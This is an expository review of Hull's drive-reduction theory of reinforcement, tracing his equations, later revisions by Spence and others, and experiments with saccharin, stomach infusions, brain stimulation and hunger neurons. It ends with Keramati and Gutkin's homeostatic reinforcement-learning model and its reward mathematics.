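Hull was also unsure what had to be reduced. Gondra found conflicting statements in Hull's main book, *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull opens the chapter on habit strength by attributing reinforcement to the diminution of a need, and mentions the accompanying fall in drive and drive stimulation only in parentheses. In the chapter's summary, he refers instead to a fall in the receptor activity characteristic of a need. According to a note, he chose this version as the more probable one. About a hundred pages later, his formal postulate again refers to the diminution of a need.

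The two versions make different predictions about when the thirsty rat is reinforced for pressing its lever, because its thirst fades well before the water reaches its blood. If reinforcement requires a reduced need, it comes long after the lever press. Gondra reports that Hull saw this difficulty with food, which takes time to digest.

If reducing drive stimulation is enough for reinforcement, reinforcement can happen quickly. But then anything that reduces signals from the hunger receptors should be reinforcing, even if it doesn't feed the animal, and relieving a need the animal can't feel should not be. Psychologists later tested these predictions with saccharin, stomach tubes and brain stimulation.

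Hull kept the need in his theory because he saw behaviour as a means of survival, which made the restoration of bodily balance the natural candidate for what an animal learns from. His notebooks show that he was also tempted to drop it. Edwin Guthrie held that a stimulus and a response become connected simply by occurring together. Hull read Guthrie's 1930 paper on this idea in 1942 and wrote that he wished he had read it twelve years earlier, because his system would have been very different.

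By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had settled on attributing primary reinforcement to "the diminution in the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". The need now only determines which receptors are relevant. On this wording, the reward signal is a decrease in a sensation, so it matches the animal's welfare only as well as the sensation does.

### The equations of 1949

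Habit strength, $H$, measures how firmly a response is connected to a stimulus. If reinforcements come at even intervals and everything else stays constant, then after $N$ of them

$$H = 1 - 10^{-aN}$$

The constant $a$ sets the speed of learning, and $H$ can approach 1 but never reach it. With an illustrative $a = 0.03$, every ten reinforcements roughly halve the gap between $H$ and 1, so $H = 1 - 10^{-0.3}$, or about 0.50, after ten reinforcements and about 0.75 after twenty.

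Habit strength alone doesn't produce behaviour. Hull multiplied it by four other quantities to get the reaction potential, $E$, which is the strength of the tendency to respond:

$$E = D \times V \times K \times J \times H$$

- $D$ is the drive.
- $V$ depends on the intensity of the stimulus that sets off the response. A dog salivates more to a loud bell than to a soft one, without having learned the loud one any better.
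- $K$ is the incentive, which rises with the weight of the food reward, though by less and less for each extra gram.
- $J$ reflects the delay between the response and the reward, and gets smaller as the delay gets longer.

$E$ fluctuates randomly, and the response occurs only when $E$ is above a threshold. If $E$ is above the threshold for two incompatible responses, the one with the higher $E$ occurs.

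Suppose $D = 8$ and that $V$, $K$ and $J$ multiply to 0.5. After ten reinforcements $E = 8 \times 0.5 \times 0.50 = 2$, and after twenty it is 3. Now let the rat eat until it is full, so that $D = 0$. Then

$$E = 0 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0$$

The rat does nothing, but $H$ is still 0.75. When the rat is hungry again the next day, $E$ returns to 3 without retraining. Thorndike had no comparable way to separate what an animal has learned from what it is ready to do.

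Multiplying habit strength by drive also implies that hungrier rats should make fewer errors at the same stage of training. Suppose the correct turn in a maze has a habit strength of 0.75 and the wrong one 0.50. With the values above, the correct turn leads by 1.0 in reaction potential. Halving the drive reduces that lead to 0.5, which random fluctuations can more easily reverse.

Gondra describes a 1942 experiment by C. T. Perin in which rats kept pressing a lever even when they were full. Hull replied that their other drives were still active, and in 1949 he assumed that at least some drives partly energise habits formed under another drive. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction that responding stops at $D = 0$ hard to test, because an experimenter can never be sure that every drive is gone.

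Drive also does not simply follow need. On Hull's 1949 curve, based on a student's dissertation, a rat's drive reaches its maximum about 59 hours after its last meal, then falls until it is barely enough to produce a response at around 100 hours, even though the rat needs food more than ever by then. Hull attributed the fall to the starving animal's growing weakness, which he represented as a separate factor within $D$. An observer who judged the rat's need by how hard it worked for food would wrongly conclude that the need was falling after hour 59.

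Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), thought Hull's multiplicative account, with later amendments, was "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess".

### Secondary reinforcement

Animals and people do many things that reduce no bodily drive at the time. Hull explained this by secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus associated with food, such as the click of a food dispenser, gains the power to reinforce actions itself. In his theory a stimulus can also gain this power from another secondary reinforcer, so whatever regularly comes before the click can become reinforcing too. A rat can therefore learn a long series of actions, starting with the one closest to the food and adding earlier ones. It needs no plan to carry out the series, because each step ends in something that already reinforces, although an observer may think the rat does each step for the sake of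 the next.

New stimuli can come to produce drives in a similar way. A buzzer that repeatedly sounds just before a shock can come to produce a drive itself, which we would probably call fear. Running from the buzzer reduces a rat's fear, and this reduction strengthens the running. On this theory, the rat responds only to a present state, even though it appears to act to prevent a future shock.

Secondary reinforcement makes the theory apply much more widely, but it weakens the claim that reinforcement *is* drive reduction, because a click does not feed a hungry animal. Hull listed secondary reinforcement as a corollary of his postulate about drive reduction, but nothing in the 1949 list explains why a click should reduce activity in the hunger receptors. If a click strengthens habits without reducing that activity, drive reduction is only the original source of reinforcement, and other events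 can also reinforce habits.

### Foresight as a chain of habits

In a 1930 paper, Hull tried to explain how an animal can react to an event before it happens. Suppose a predator's approach has five stages, and the animal reacts to each of them, ending with flight. Each reaction produces sensations from the animal's own muscles, and these become connected to the next reaction. After some repetitions, the first stage is enough to set off the whole chain of reactions. This chain can run faster than the events outside, so the animal can flee before the fifth stage arrives.

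In the same paper Hull treated purpose as a stimulus, typically hunger pangs, that persists throughout a series of actions. Because it persists, it becomes connected to every response in the series. In his example, the sensations from the first act evoke the second act with a strength of 2 units, and the persisting stimulus adds 2 more, for a total of 4. But the persisting stimulus evokes the final act with a strength of 5, so the animal skips the intermediate steps. Hull compared this to a person who has just worked out 49 × 67 on paper and, when asked again, answers 3283 at once.

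Hunger pangs are a poor guide to a particular goal because many foods relieve them. Hull's 1925 notes show that he had been troubled by Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which looked for sticks to reach food with. He couldn't see how a mere tool became something to seek. Gondra (2009) dates Hull's more specific mechanism to 1930, when Hull was trying to explain the attraction of goals, a central idea of Köhler's Gestalt school.

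Hull named this mechanism the fractional anticipatory goal response. The goal response is eating, and parts of it don't require food. A rat can't swallow a pellet while running through a maze, but it can salivate or make small chewing movements. Hunger is present both at the start of the maze and at the food, so it becomes connected to these small movements and starts to evoke them at the beginning of a run. Hull wrote $r_G$ for the movements and $s_G$ for the sensations they produce. On rewarded runs $s_G$ accompanies every turn, so it becomes connected to the turns that lead to food and helps to evoke them on later runs.

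Hull considered this "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". He used it to derive several kinds of behaviour that look purposive:

- **Getting round an obstacle.** If a rat has learned two routes to the same food, $s_G$ is connected to both. A barrier extinguishes the response of taking the usual route, and $s_G$ then evokes the other.
- **Disappointment.** Otto Tinklepaugh's monkeys worked for one kind of food and often refused another that he had secretly put in its place, although they would normally have eaten it. In Hull's account, the monkey's anticipatory movements belong to eating the first food. The substitute frustrates them, and the resulting extinction spreads to eating the substitute.
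- **Transfer.** If a rat reaches the same food in a new place by one familiar series of actions, $r_G$ becomes connected to the new surroundings. It can then evoke the other familiar series there without practice.

The British Psychological Society's *History and philosophy* applies the idea to a boy whose need to urinate suddenly became desperate as he approached the toilet door.

The mechanism is ingenious but limited in what it can represent. Since $s_G$ is a sensation of chewing or licking, it lets an animal distinguish two outcomes only if the animal consumes them differently. A mouse licks at dehydrating salt water and fresh water in much the same way, so its anticipatory licking couldn't indicate which one lay ahead. Also, $s_G$ guides the animal only through connections formed by earlier reinforcement, so rats that seem to learn a maze before finding any food in it are a serious difficulty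 for the theory.

### Crespi's rats and the incentive term

In the early 1940s Hull wrote in his notebook that his system failed in its treatment of motivation. He thought this might be the main difference between his system and that of Edward Tolman, a psychologist who emphasised incentives and explained behaviour by what animals expect. In *Principles of Behavior*, a larger reward affects behaviour by building a stronger habit. Habits in that system form slowly and hardly fade, so the size of a reward should have a slow and lasting effect.

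Leo Crespi's experiments, published in 1942, did not fit this. He trained rats to run down an alley for different amounts of food, including 1, 16 and 256 pellets, and the rats with larger rewards ran faster. He then gave them all 16 pellets. Rats used to 256 soon slowed down and ended up slower than rats that had received 16 all along, while rats used to 1 sped up and ended up faster than that group. TCU's *How it all began*, a timeline of research on frustration, lists these results as the depression and elation effects.

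A rat can't have unlearned the alley in a few runs, so Hull moved the size of the reward into a separate multiplier, $K$. A cut in food now lowers $E$ at once without changing $H$, which explains why the rats slowed down so quickly but not why they slowed down so much. $K$ depends only on the current reward, so rats switched from 256 pellets to 16 should slow only to the speed of rats that had always received 16. Hull's earlier theorem about disappointment might account for the further drop, but it is not part of the equation.

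The undershoot is the better established of Crespi's two effects. *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* describes it as among the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology. The overshoot has been harder to reproduce. Kenneth Spence, Hull's former student, suspected that Crespi's rats were still getting faster with practice when the reward changed, and that this explained some of their gain.

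According to *Reward magnitude shifts*, rats trained with large rewards continue to run differently from rats trained with small ones after both groups stop getting food. Read literally, $K$ depends only on the food now in the goal box, so it would be zero for both groups and neither would run at all. $K$ must therefore depend on something the rat retains from earlier runs.

### Spence's revision

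Spence supplied that something by basing $K$ on the anticipatory goal response. A rat that has eaten large meals at the end of the alley makes stronger anticipatory movements there, and these give it more incentive to run. A teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, sets the two formulas side by side. Leaving out $V$ and $J$ and writing $I$ for inhibition, the build-up of opposition to a response, they are

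$$E_{\text{Hull}} = D \times K \times H - I, \qquad E_{\text{Spence}} = H \times (D + K) - I$$

Under Hull's formula, a rat that isn't hungry does nothing, however good the food. Spence's formula allows incentive to make up for missing drive, so if $H = 0.75$, $D = 0$, $K = 4$ and there is no inhibition, then $E = 3$. Spence's version seems closer to ordinary life, where people who are no longer hungry will still go and get dessert.

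Hull's student Spence also changed the theory of learning. He held that habit strength grows when a response occurs together with a stimulus, whether or not reinforcement follows, and that reinforcement affects only the incentive. He therefore gave up Hull's claim that drive reduction forms the connection between stimulus and response. In Spence's account, food mainly motivates the animal to run.

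What determines $K$ remained unclear. *Magnitude of reward in selective learning* reports that Spence proposed in 1956 that $K$ depends on how vigorously the animal consumes the reward, rather than on how much practice it has had doing so. Most studies seemed to support him, but none had used enough trials to be sure that the rats had reached their final speed.

### Where a goal could be found

None of the five terms in Hull's 1949 equation represents an outcome that the rat is trying to bring about. $H$ connects a stimulus to a response, as Thorndike's law did. $D$ energises every habit alike, $V$ measures an intensity, and $J$ measures a delay. $K$ comes closest because it depends on the food, but it is just a number. If two different foods give the same $K$, the equation does not distinguish a rat running for one from a rat running for the other.

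The drive stimulus distinguishes hunger from thirst, but it is the sensation of a lack, and a rat can feel hungry without anticipating any particular food. The remaining candidate, $s_G$, does differ between outcomes that the animal consumes differently. Hull made it central to his 1937 definition of a goal as the reinforcing state towards which an animal's $r_G$ directs its behaviour. On this definition, a rat that runs to food without any anticipatory chewing or salivation has no goal, even if it finds its way round every obstacle. The definition also requires every goal to be reinforcing, so it rules out in advance one way in which goals and rewards might differ.

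Hull wrote little about the anticipatory goal response in *Principles of Behavior*. Gondra mentions a lack of space as the apparent reason, but Spence believed that reading Thorndike's 1932 book had turned Hull back towards reinforcement. Hull also left the anticipatory goal response out of his eighteen postulates of 1949.

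## Experiments that separate bodily need from reinforcement

Hull claimed that primary reinforcement, the kind that needs no earlier learning, occurs whenever an event reduces a drive, and only then. From about 1950, psychologists looked for exceptions to both parts of this claim. They gave animals rewards that met no bodily need, and they fed animals in ways that bypassed the mouth.

### A sweet taste with no food in it

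Saccharin tastes sweet but has no nutritional value, and it passes through the body chemically unchanged. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby let hungry rats earn a saccharin solution, and the rats learned the response that produced it. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, quote the two as calling this work "essentially sham-feeding experiments". Rats eat as much as usual after drinking saccharin, so it does not appear to reduce their hunger. The habit forms even though the fall in hunger in Hull's chain is missing.

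Sheffield and Roby's rats kept their preference for saccharin over repeated tests, although it gave them no nourishment. Other rats ran down an alley for dry pellets of saccharin and kaolin, a clay, and showed no sign of extinction after 250 trials. These results are evidence against the drive theorist's reply that sweetness is a secondary reinforcer, which might have gained its power as the click of a food dispenser does, because nourishment usually follows it. If so, that power should fade once nourishment stops following the taste. The dry pellets also rule out the possibility that rats work for saccharin solution because it is mostly water. Valenstein and Weber add that young rats prefer saccharin to a solution of lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk.

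Hull's own answer relied on the drive stimulus. As *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains it, anything that enters an empty stomach might quiet hunger pangs for a while, even if it contains no energy. But plain water would fill the stomach just as well, and rats prefer saccharin solution to water.

Valenstein and Weber made the better objection that psychologists had assumed saccharin was inert just because it wasn't food. They injected rats with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, aiming for a dose that would kill about half of untreated animals. Across nine tests with 154 rats, those that drank saccharin died more often than those that drank water. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* suggests a reason. Sweet tastes normally come just before sugar enters the blood, so the taste alone can trigger a learned drop in blood sugar. Long access to saccharin extinguished this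 response, but long access to glucose did not. So saccharin does affect the body, but Hull's theory requires it to reduce a need, and a drop in blood sugar would, if anything, slightly increase the rat's need for food.

Real food is still a better reinforcer than sweetness alone. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) report that taste alone made animals prefer a solution and consume more of it, but only sucrose led them to work harder for it over time. But animals don't always choose the more nutritious option. Well-fed rats choose a 3% glucose solution over saccharin, yet in one experiment rats on short rations chose saccharin for 30 days. This result doesn't always occur, but when it does, a rat may starve even though glucose is available.

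### Copulation cut short

Sheffield's next reinforcer seemed to increase the drive. In 1951 he, Wulff and Backer ran sexually inexperienced male rats through a maze to a female in heat. Each male could mount her, but the experimenters took him away before he ejaculated. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* notes that a male's sex drive was probably low at the start, since the female's scent arouses it. The encounter should therefore have left the males more aroused than before. They learned anyway, and the males that showed the most interest in the female learned best.

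Sheffield concluded that performing a consummatory response, such as eating, drinking or mating, reinforces behavior, and that more vigorous responses reinforce it more. A defender of Hull could say that each mount brings brief relief, even if the male ends up more aroused. This is possible, but unless the relief can be measured separately from the learning, the explanation is circular in the way that drive reduction was supposed to avoid.

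### Curious monkeys and the supply of drives

Monkeys like puzzles, and neither hunger nor sex explains why. Harry Harlow (1950) found that rhesus monkeys learned to take a mechanical puzzle apart and kept doing it for hours, with no food or other external reward. Robert Butler (1953) shut monkeys in a dim box, where they learned which of two coloured doors to push for a look outside. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* reports that in Butler and Harlow's later work with a similar box, the sight of a toy train was a stronger incentive than the sight of a bowl of fruit.

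Many psychologists responded by adding a drive. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes how theorists added drives for activity, exploration and manipulation to their original list of hunger, thirst, pain, maternal and sex drives. He accepted that psychologists needed some exploratory drive if they were to think in terms of drives at all, but warned that "We must not multiply drives beyond reason".

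Hebb reports an experiment that supports the idea of a curiosity drive. Bexton, Heron and Scott paid college students $20 a day, far more than they could earn elsewhere, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch very little. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then wanted almost any kind of stimulation. Some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report, and one gave up the money for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day. Deprivation made them seek stimulation, much as it makes a rat seek food.

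But a curiosity drive lacks the bodily deficit that begins Hull's chain. Zuckerman says in *Theoretical Background* that proponents of the drive traced it to novel stimuli or tensions within the brain, whereas other drives came from the viscera or hormones. If so, Hull can no longer say that a view is reinforcing because it restores the body's balance.

It is also unclear whether looking reduces curiosity. If novel stimuli arouse curiosity, a monkey that opens a door and sees a toy train becomes more curious. A defender of drive reduction could say that the closed door arouses the curiosity and the view relieves it. This might be true, but testing it would require measuring the monkey's curiosity before and after it looks.

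Adding a drive makes the theory circular when the only evidence for the drive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Hunger has independent evidence, because an experimenter can produce it by withholding food and check it by measuring how much the animal eats. Similar evidence could support a curiosity drive, and the isolation experiment is a first step towards providing it.

Some attempts to measure drives don't help separate bodily need from reinforcement. The psychologist Carl Warden measured several drives, including an exploratory one, by how often a rat would cross an electrified grille to reach something. This measures how hard the rat will work for the thing, so it can't also explain why the rat works for it. Premack found a more extreme case, in which the chance to play pinball reinforces some children's behaviour. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* says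 that a pinball drive "does not bear extended scrutiny, to put it politely". Premack could predict the effect from how much each child freely chose to play, without assuming any drive.

Hebb preferred a single drive, which he identified with the activity of an arousal system in the brain stem. This system keeps the rest of the brain responsive but does not direct behaviour. Related theories propose that each animal has an optimal level of arousal and that anything bringing it closer to that level is reinforcing. On this view, a rise in arousal can reinforce a bored monkey's behaviour, and a fall can reinforce a starving rat's. However, experimenters rarely know an animal's optimal or current level of arousal. The theories also seem to predict that a hungry, over-aroused animal should avoid novelty, but hungry animals are more likely to respond to it.

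### Milk through a tube

To test whether reducing a drive is enough for reinforcement, an experimenter has to feed an animal without letting it taste anything. Neal Miller, a leading drive theorist at Yale, and Kessen did this in 1952 with rats they trained in a T-shaped maze. Some rats drank milk, others had milk pumped directly into the stomach, and a third group had a salt solution pumped in.

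The rats that received milk in the stomach did learn, more slowly than the rats that drank it but better than the rats that received the salt solution. Miller and Kessen took this as confirmation of drive reduction, and it is good evidence for the theory. The salt solution also filled the stomach through a tube, so neither fullness nor the tube can explain the result. Sheffield's theory doesn't explain it either, since a rat with milk flowing into its stomach isn't performing a consummatory response.

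The advantage of drinking is harder to interpret. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* counts it against Hull, because the same milk reached the stomach in both groups. Miller replied that milk taken by mouth also reduces hunger more than the same milk given by tube. This reconciles the result with drive reduction, but only if the drive depends partly on what passes through the mouth and not just on what the body has received.

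Later experiments with levers gave weaker evidence that food delivered straight to the stomach is reinforcing. In 1962 Epstein and Teitelbaum reported that rats would press a bar for liquid food delivered this way. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman tried to repeat this, failed, and worked out why. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated the food and delivered it through a tube that ran down the rat's nose and throat, so each press gave the rat a cold sensation in the throat as well as a meal.

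Holman's rats also pressed for cold food. When he warmed the food, or ran the tube under the skin so that the tube bypassed the throat, rats were much less likely to press. The few that managed to feed themselves licked and gnawed the bar so much that they looked to him as if they were eating it. When he used a retractable bar, which gave them little chance to do this, the rats did not press for food at all. They did press when he paired the stomach food with a saccharin solution too weak for rats to press for alone.

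Holman concluded that food in the stomach probably makes the accompanying sensations in the mouth more reinforcing, rather than reinforcing pressing directly. This could also explain Miller and Kessen's result, since the milk group had both nourishment and the sensations of the tube, while the salt-solution group had only the sensations.

David McFarland found a similar result with water in 1969. He trained thirsty doves to peck a key for water, then disconnected that key and gave them another. Doves that could drink the water from the new key soon switched to it. For other doves, the new key sent the same amount of water straight to the stomach. This met their need for water but did not reinforce pecking, so they did not learn to use the key.

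### Sensors that stand in for energy

Food put directly into the stomach does reinforce a preference for the flavour that preceded it. In another experiment, Holman let hungry rats drink flavoured saccharin for five minutes and then put eggnog into their stomachs. On alternate days they drank a different flavour and received water instead of eggnog. When he later offered both flavours with no infusion, about 65% of what the rats drank was the flavour that had preceded eggnog, although this preference lasted only 20 minutes.

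Holman presented this as a test of Hull's theory, and the rats were hungry, so reducing that need could have caused the effect. But in 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum obtained a far stronger effect with rats that had unlimited food, which shows that a rat can learn from energy without being short of it. These rats received a starch derivative in the stomach while they drank one of the flavours. They came to choose that flavour 96% of the time, and the preference lasted for as long as 40 days after the starch stopped.

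Further work in Sclafani's laboratory suggests that animals don't learn from energy itself. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour when it came with a stomach infusion of a glucose-like substance that the body can't use as fuel. They did not learn to prefer a flavour that came with fructose, a sugar that does supply calories. A likely explanation is a protein in the gut, SGLT1, that binds glucose and similar molecules but not fructose. In nature, a meal that activates this sensor nearly always provides energy, so learning from the sensor rather than from energy itself works well enough.

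In 1949, Hull attributed reinforcement to a fall in receptor activity. He was right to look to receptors, but glucose in the gut activates a sensor, and his definition doesn't explain why an increase in receptor activity should reinforce.

Some experiments do look like direct regulation of energy. In work by de Araujo and colleagues, which Sclafani also reviews, hungry mice licked a dry metal spout to send a fat emulsion into their stomachs. They licked less when the emulsion was richer, so they took in about the same number of calories per hour. Sclafani points out that licking a spout stimulates the mouth, just as gnawing the bar did for Holman's rats. Mice also lick for glucose delivered to the stomach but not for fructose with the same number of calories, which again points to a sensor.

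### Electrodes in the brain

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that electricity could replace both the food and the sensation. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) describes how Olds, who was new to the surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and put it much too far forward. When he switched on the current whenever the rat was in one corner of a table, the rat kept going back to that corner. If he chose a different place, the rat came to prefer that place instead. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports results from rats that pressed a bar to stimulate themselves.

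*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat in the box pressed the pedal five times an hour or less once it found that pressing did nothing. With an electrode in the most effective brain region, a rat might press 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

Olds found that rats sought stimulation even when no recent stimulation could have compelled them to. He put them in a maze with a pedal at the end. On the first run of the first day, they took more than 100 seconds on average. By the first run of the fourth day, they took 12, although they had received no stimulation yet that day. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get three more stimulations. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to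 reach food.

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control eating, spent so much of the hour stimulating themselves that they ate too little to survive. Such strong reinforcement can't come from reducing the animal's need.

Not every site had such an effect. Rats with electrodes in one forebrain area seemed to become sated. A rat might press 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session but no more than 1,000 times in total if it had the pedal for 24 hours.

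Olds thought his results greatly weakened the drive theory, which treats a reward as a fall in stimulation. He was adding stimulation, yet rats worked to get it at 36 of the 76 electrodes he had placed in a rough sample of brain sites, and avoided it at only 11.

A drive theorist can reply that the current might imitate the signal that food normally produces when it reduces hunger. Some of Olds's evidence supports a link with particular drives. Hunger made rats press faster at some sites, and testosterone did so at others. Each tended to slow pressing at the sites where the other sped it up.

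Olds found that the hypothalamic sites where stimulation made rats eat more usually produced extremely high rates of pressing, while sites where it sometimes made them eat less produced much slower ones. If the current worked by reducing hunger, rats should have eaten less while receiving it. He allowed that the current might reduce some conflicting drive, or might reach separate drive and reward cells that lie close together. The idea of neighboring cells is reasonable, because an electrode affects many cells at once. The idea of a conflicting drive has the same weakness as the pinball drive unless somebody can identify that drive.

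### Switching hunger on and off

Newer methods avoid the problem of neighbouring cells. Experimenters can now use light or drugs to control only the brain's hunger neurons.

In 2015 Betley and colleagues used these methods to revive part of Hull's theory. Mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while their hunger neurons were active, and hungry mice came to prefer those they had experienced while the neurons were quietened. Thirst neurons also carried an unpleasant signal. The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa* likewise concludes that stimulating hunger neurons is aversive when no food is available. So an animal can learn from a reduction in drive even when its bodily need hasn't changed.

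Recordings also help explain how drive reduction could reinforce behavior even though digestion is slow, which was a difficulty for Hull. The hunger neurons stop firing within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, so drive drops early enough to reinforce whatever the mouse did to find the food.

Why does a mouse eat at all if its hunger neurons are quiet by the time the meal begins? Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as if they had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by half an hour weakened the effect only modestly. After an hour of stimulation, mice also worked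 for food, pressing the lever that delivered it 223 times on average and a lever that did nothing 28 times.

Chen and colleagues found that this lasting effect made food more rewarding. They gave mice two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, and stimulated the hunger neurons for 30 minutes before each serving of the flavour the mice liked less. After four days the mice preferred that flavour, whereas Betley's mice had learned to avoid a flavour that came with hunger-neuron activity. The timing probably matters, because the neurons were active while Betley's mice were tasting, but Chen's stimulation had stopped before the mice got the gel. A drive theorist could count Chen's result as support for drive reduction, since the gel arrived just after the artificial hunger ended.

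The lever experiments are harder for that theorist to explain. If reducing hunger is reinforcing, mice should press a lever to switch their hunger neurons off, but neither Betley's nor Chen's mice would do this. Instead, Chen and colleagues found that well-fed mice would press a lever to switch the neurons *on* for five seconds at a time if food had been available during training. Mice trained without food hardly pressed. The neurons' activity was therefore not rewarding in itself, and seems to have become rewarding because it made eating more enjoyable or worthwhile.

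The review *Obesity* suggests that the two findings may be compatible if hunger-neuron activity is unpleasant without food and rewarding with it. People similarly find hunger miserable on a long journey but welcome on the way to a good dinner. However, this proposal doesn't explain why a mouse with no food won't press a lever to end the unpleasantness.

Thirst works differently from hunger. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice with access to water, the mice licked about 508 times, compared with 3 times without stimulation. But an hour of stimulation before the mice had access to water had no effect on how much they drank. Hull gave one account of how every drive energises behaviour, but hunger and thirst do so over different time courses.

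In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025) gave mice 40% of their usual food and offered them saccharin solution for four hours a day before feeding. These mice drank increasing amounts over several days, while well-fed mice did not. Artificially activating the AgRP neurons that drive hunger made well-fed mice drink more saccharin, and inhibiting the neurons made underfed mice drink less. Hunger had made saccharin more appealing even though it could not relieve the energy shortage.

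### The version of drive reduction that survives

Judson Brown, who had more sympathy for Hull's theory than most, conceded in 1961 that it might be inadequate, but he thought no other theory of motivation had led to so much experimental work. He was right to judge the theory's adequacy separately from the research it led to, because the experiments that damaged the theory also show which part of it is worth keeping.

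The claim that reinforcement is the reduction of a bodily need is false. Rats will work for saccharin and for electrical stimulation of the brain, neither of which meets a need. Fructose supplies energy, which the body does need, yet mice don't learn to prefer a flavour paired with it. The broader claim that every reinforcer reduces some drive is of little use if its defenders can invent a drive after each experiment, because then no result could refute it.

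Good evidence supports the narrower claim that signals which normally come before nourishment, such as the sight of food, can reduce activity in the neurons that produce a drive, and that animals learn to prefer what accompanies this reduction. Soltysik (1975), in *Post-Consummatory Arousal of Drive as a Mechanism of Incentive Motivation*, had already proposed something similar, that a reward, or a learned signal for it, inhibits a central drive process. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the idea a mathematical form in which the brain estimates from taste how much an outcome will help the body.

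Even this narrower mechanism is only one source of reinforcement. It doesn't explain the behaviour of Butler's monkeys, and it doesn't easily explain that of mice that won't press a lever to end their hunger. Hunger also makes food, and even saccharin, more rewarding while it lasts, and this effect doesn't depend on the hunger being reduced. In Hull's theory, drive boosted all habits alike, whereas the hungry mice in Chen's experiment pressed the lever that brought food and mostly ignored the other one.

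## Reward computed from distance to a bodily set point

Hull treated drive as a single quantity that energises every habit. Keramati and Gutkin treat it as a distance. They represent the state of the body as a point $H_t$ in a space with one dimension for each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature, glucose and the concentration of the blood. The ideal state is another point, the set point $H^*$. Drive grows with the distance between the two:

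$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and $h_i^*$ is its ideal value. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

An outcome that moves the body away from its set point produces a negative reward, so the same meal can reward a hungry animal and punish an overfed one. This definition of reward also avoids the circularity that Thorndike's critics objected to, because a physiologist can measure a deviation in body temperature without knowing what the animal will learn from it.

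The exponents $m$ and $n$ control the shape of the drive. With $m=n=1$, drive is the sum of the absolute deviations. Keramati and Gutkin call this the Euclidean distance, but it equals straight-line distance only when the body has a single variable. With more than one, straight-line distance requires $m=n=2$, as the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues states. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) notes that any measure of distance from the set point could in principle be used. It adds that the internal variables must be part of the state the agent responds to. Otherwise the agent couldn't learn to eat when hungry and stop when full.

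Keramati and Gutkin prefer $n>m>1$, because this makes drive rise faster the further the body is from its set point. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, an animal with a food deficit of 3 and no other needs has a drive of 9. One unit of food reduces the deficit to 2 and the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. An animal with a deficit of only 1 would get a reward of 1 from the same food. If the hungrier animal also has a water deficit of 3, the food reduces its drive from 12.73 to 9.85, so the reward is only 2.88.

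Thirst makes food less rewarding, whereas in Hull's theory it would add energy to the habit of seeking food. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way. For example, a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

The same curve penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones with the same total, which makes an agent cautious. When Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated agent two compartments with the same average supply of energy, it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

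### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Write $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_1+\gamma D_1-\gamma D_2+\gamma^2D_2-\dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. It has a minus sign as the end of one step, and a plus sign, with one more factor of $\gamma$, as the start of the next. Collecting the pairs gives

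$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the total discounted reward is the present deviation, $D_0$, minus a weighted average of all future deviations. The agent can't change $D_0$, so it can earn more only by reducing that average. The behaviour that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set point.

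If $\gamma=1$, the pairs cancel completely and only the end points count. Consider two paths that start with a deviation of 30 and end at the set point:

| Path | Deviations | Rewards | Total at $\gamma=0.9$ | Total at $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 0, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30, 60, 0 | −30, 60 | 24 | 30 |

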